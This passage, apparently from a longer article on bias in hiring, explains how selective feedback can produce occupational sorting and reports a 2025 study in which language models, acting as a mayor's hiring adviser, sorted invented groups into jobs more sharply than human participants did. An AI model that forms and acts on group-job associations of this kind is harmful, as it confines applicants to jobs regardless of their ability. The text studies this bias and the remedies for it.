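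The published version also lets the gap change with women's share. The researchers fitted a straight line to the gaps of the 28 occupations and used it to set the gap in each new round, so an imbalance accelerates. Suppose an occupation starts with 45% women and the TPR for men stays at 80%. The gap is zero at 50% women and changes by 0.36 points for each point of female share, which is the slope for the smallest BERT models. Women's share then falls by only 0.6 points in the first round but is down to 36% after ten. If women start at just above 50%, their share rises instead.

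Using the line this way assumes that the pattern across occupations at a single moment would also hold within one occupation over time. Nobody has checked this by retraining a classifier on each new pool. Like the theorem, the simulation leaves out people wrongly labelled as surgeons. It shows how a gap would compound under these rules, but is not evidence that any workforce has changed this way.

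### Learning only from the people hired

That simulation requires an initial imbalance, but a decision-maker who learns from experience can create one where none existed. The cause is selective feedback, in that an employer finds out how well someone does a job only after hiring them.

Take an employer who has to fill the same job repeatedly from four equally able groups, in which 90% of people would succeed. The employer estimates each group's chance of success as

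(successes + 1) ÷ (hires + 2)

and always hires from the group with the highest estimate. All four groups start at 1/2, so the first choice is arbitrary. If that person succeeds, their group rises to 2/3 and the others stay at 1/2. The employer hires from the same group again and will consider another only if its failures catch up with its successes. The chance of that ever happening is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one in nine. In the other eight cases out of nine, the employer never hires from another group and so never learns that they are just as good.

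If the employer fills a second job in the same way, a different group may get that job first and keep it. The records will then show one group as doctors and another as janitors. A classifier trained on those records could lower its average loss by using group membership, as the biography classifiers do with gender, even though the groups never differed in ability.

An existing stereotype makes an employer more likely to keep underestimating a group of workers. An employer who starts out thinking that female electricians are slightly less likely to succeed than male ones will hire men first. As long as most of those men succeed, the employer will keep hiring men and get no evidence to correct the estimate for women.

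### Language models as hiring managers

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models develop biases this way. The researchers, at Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted an experiment that psychologists had run on people. A model advises the mayor of an invented city and fills one job in each of 40 rounds, choosing between four applicants from groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, the researchers tell the model whether the person succeeded, but they don't tell it that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

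The jobs fall into four kinds, represented by doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. The stratification index measures how far each group is confined to particular kinds of job:

index = 2 − average over groups of the entropy of the group's jobs, in bits

Entropy is 2 bits when a group's jobs are spread evenly over the four kinds and 0 when they are all of one kind. The index therefore runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (complete sorting).

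| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Leading models tested, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. The leading models sorted the groups more than people did, and newer and larger models did so more than older ones from the same family. Models with better scores on BBQ, a standard test for familiar stereotypes, tended to sort the groups more.

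The groups were invented, but a model might still associate a name like "Tufa" with some kind of work. Wu and colleagues checked this by comparing 30 runs of each model. The jobs each group got varied between runs about as much as between human participants. A fixed association would have produced the same pattern each time, so most of the sorting must have come from the feedback within each run. Tech Brew describes a model that learned one hire had failed as a doctor, a random outcome, and then avoided hiring doctors from that group and gave its members jobs as janitors.

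The models were also poor at finding real differences. In another version, each group was best at one kind of job, succeeding 90% of the time, compared with 75% to 85% at the others. When asked afterwards which group was best at each kind, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

Results under changed conditions fit the selective-feedback explanation. When the researchers lowered the success rate to 10%, most first hires failed, the models tried other groups, and sorting generally fell. More random sampling made little difference. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Relevant information thus reduced the models' use of group membership, as more informative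 text does for a biography classifier, but Claude and Gemini still sorted people well above the random level.

Making diversity part of the goal was the most effective remedy. Almost every model except Gemini then sorted the groups less than random choice would. Telling the models to be fair, or describing fairness as a value of the city, worked less well. Wu and colleagues warn that if groups do differ in success rates, for instance because of education, rewarding diversity can lower the number of successful hires.

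The experiment shows that language models can form a link between group and job from feedback alone, but not how often they do so in practice. The models date from 2025 or earlier, made all their decisions in one conversation and learned the outcomes immediately, whereas an employer may wait months to find out whether someone is good at a job. None of the groups was a gender, so the experiment also did not test how quickly such feedback would strengthen or weaken a model's existing association between women and nursing.
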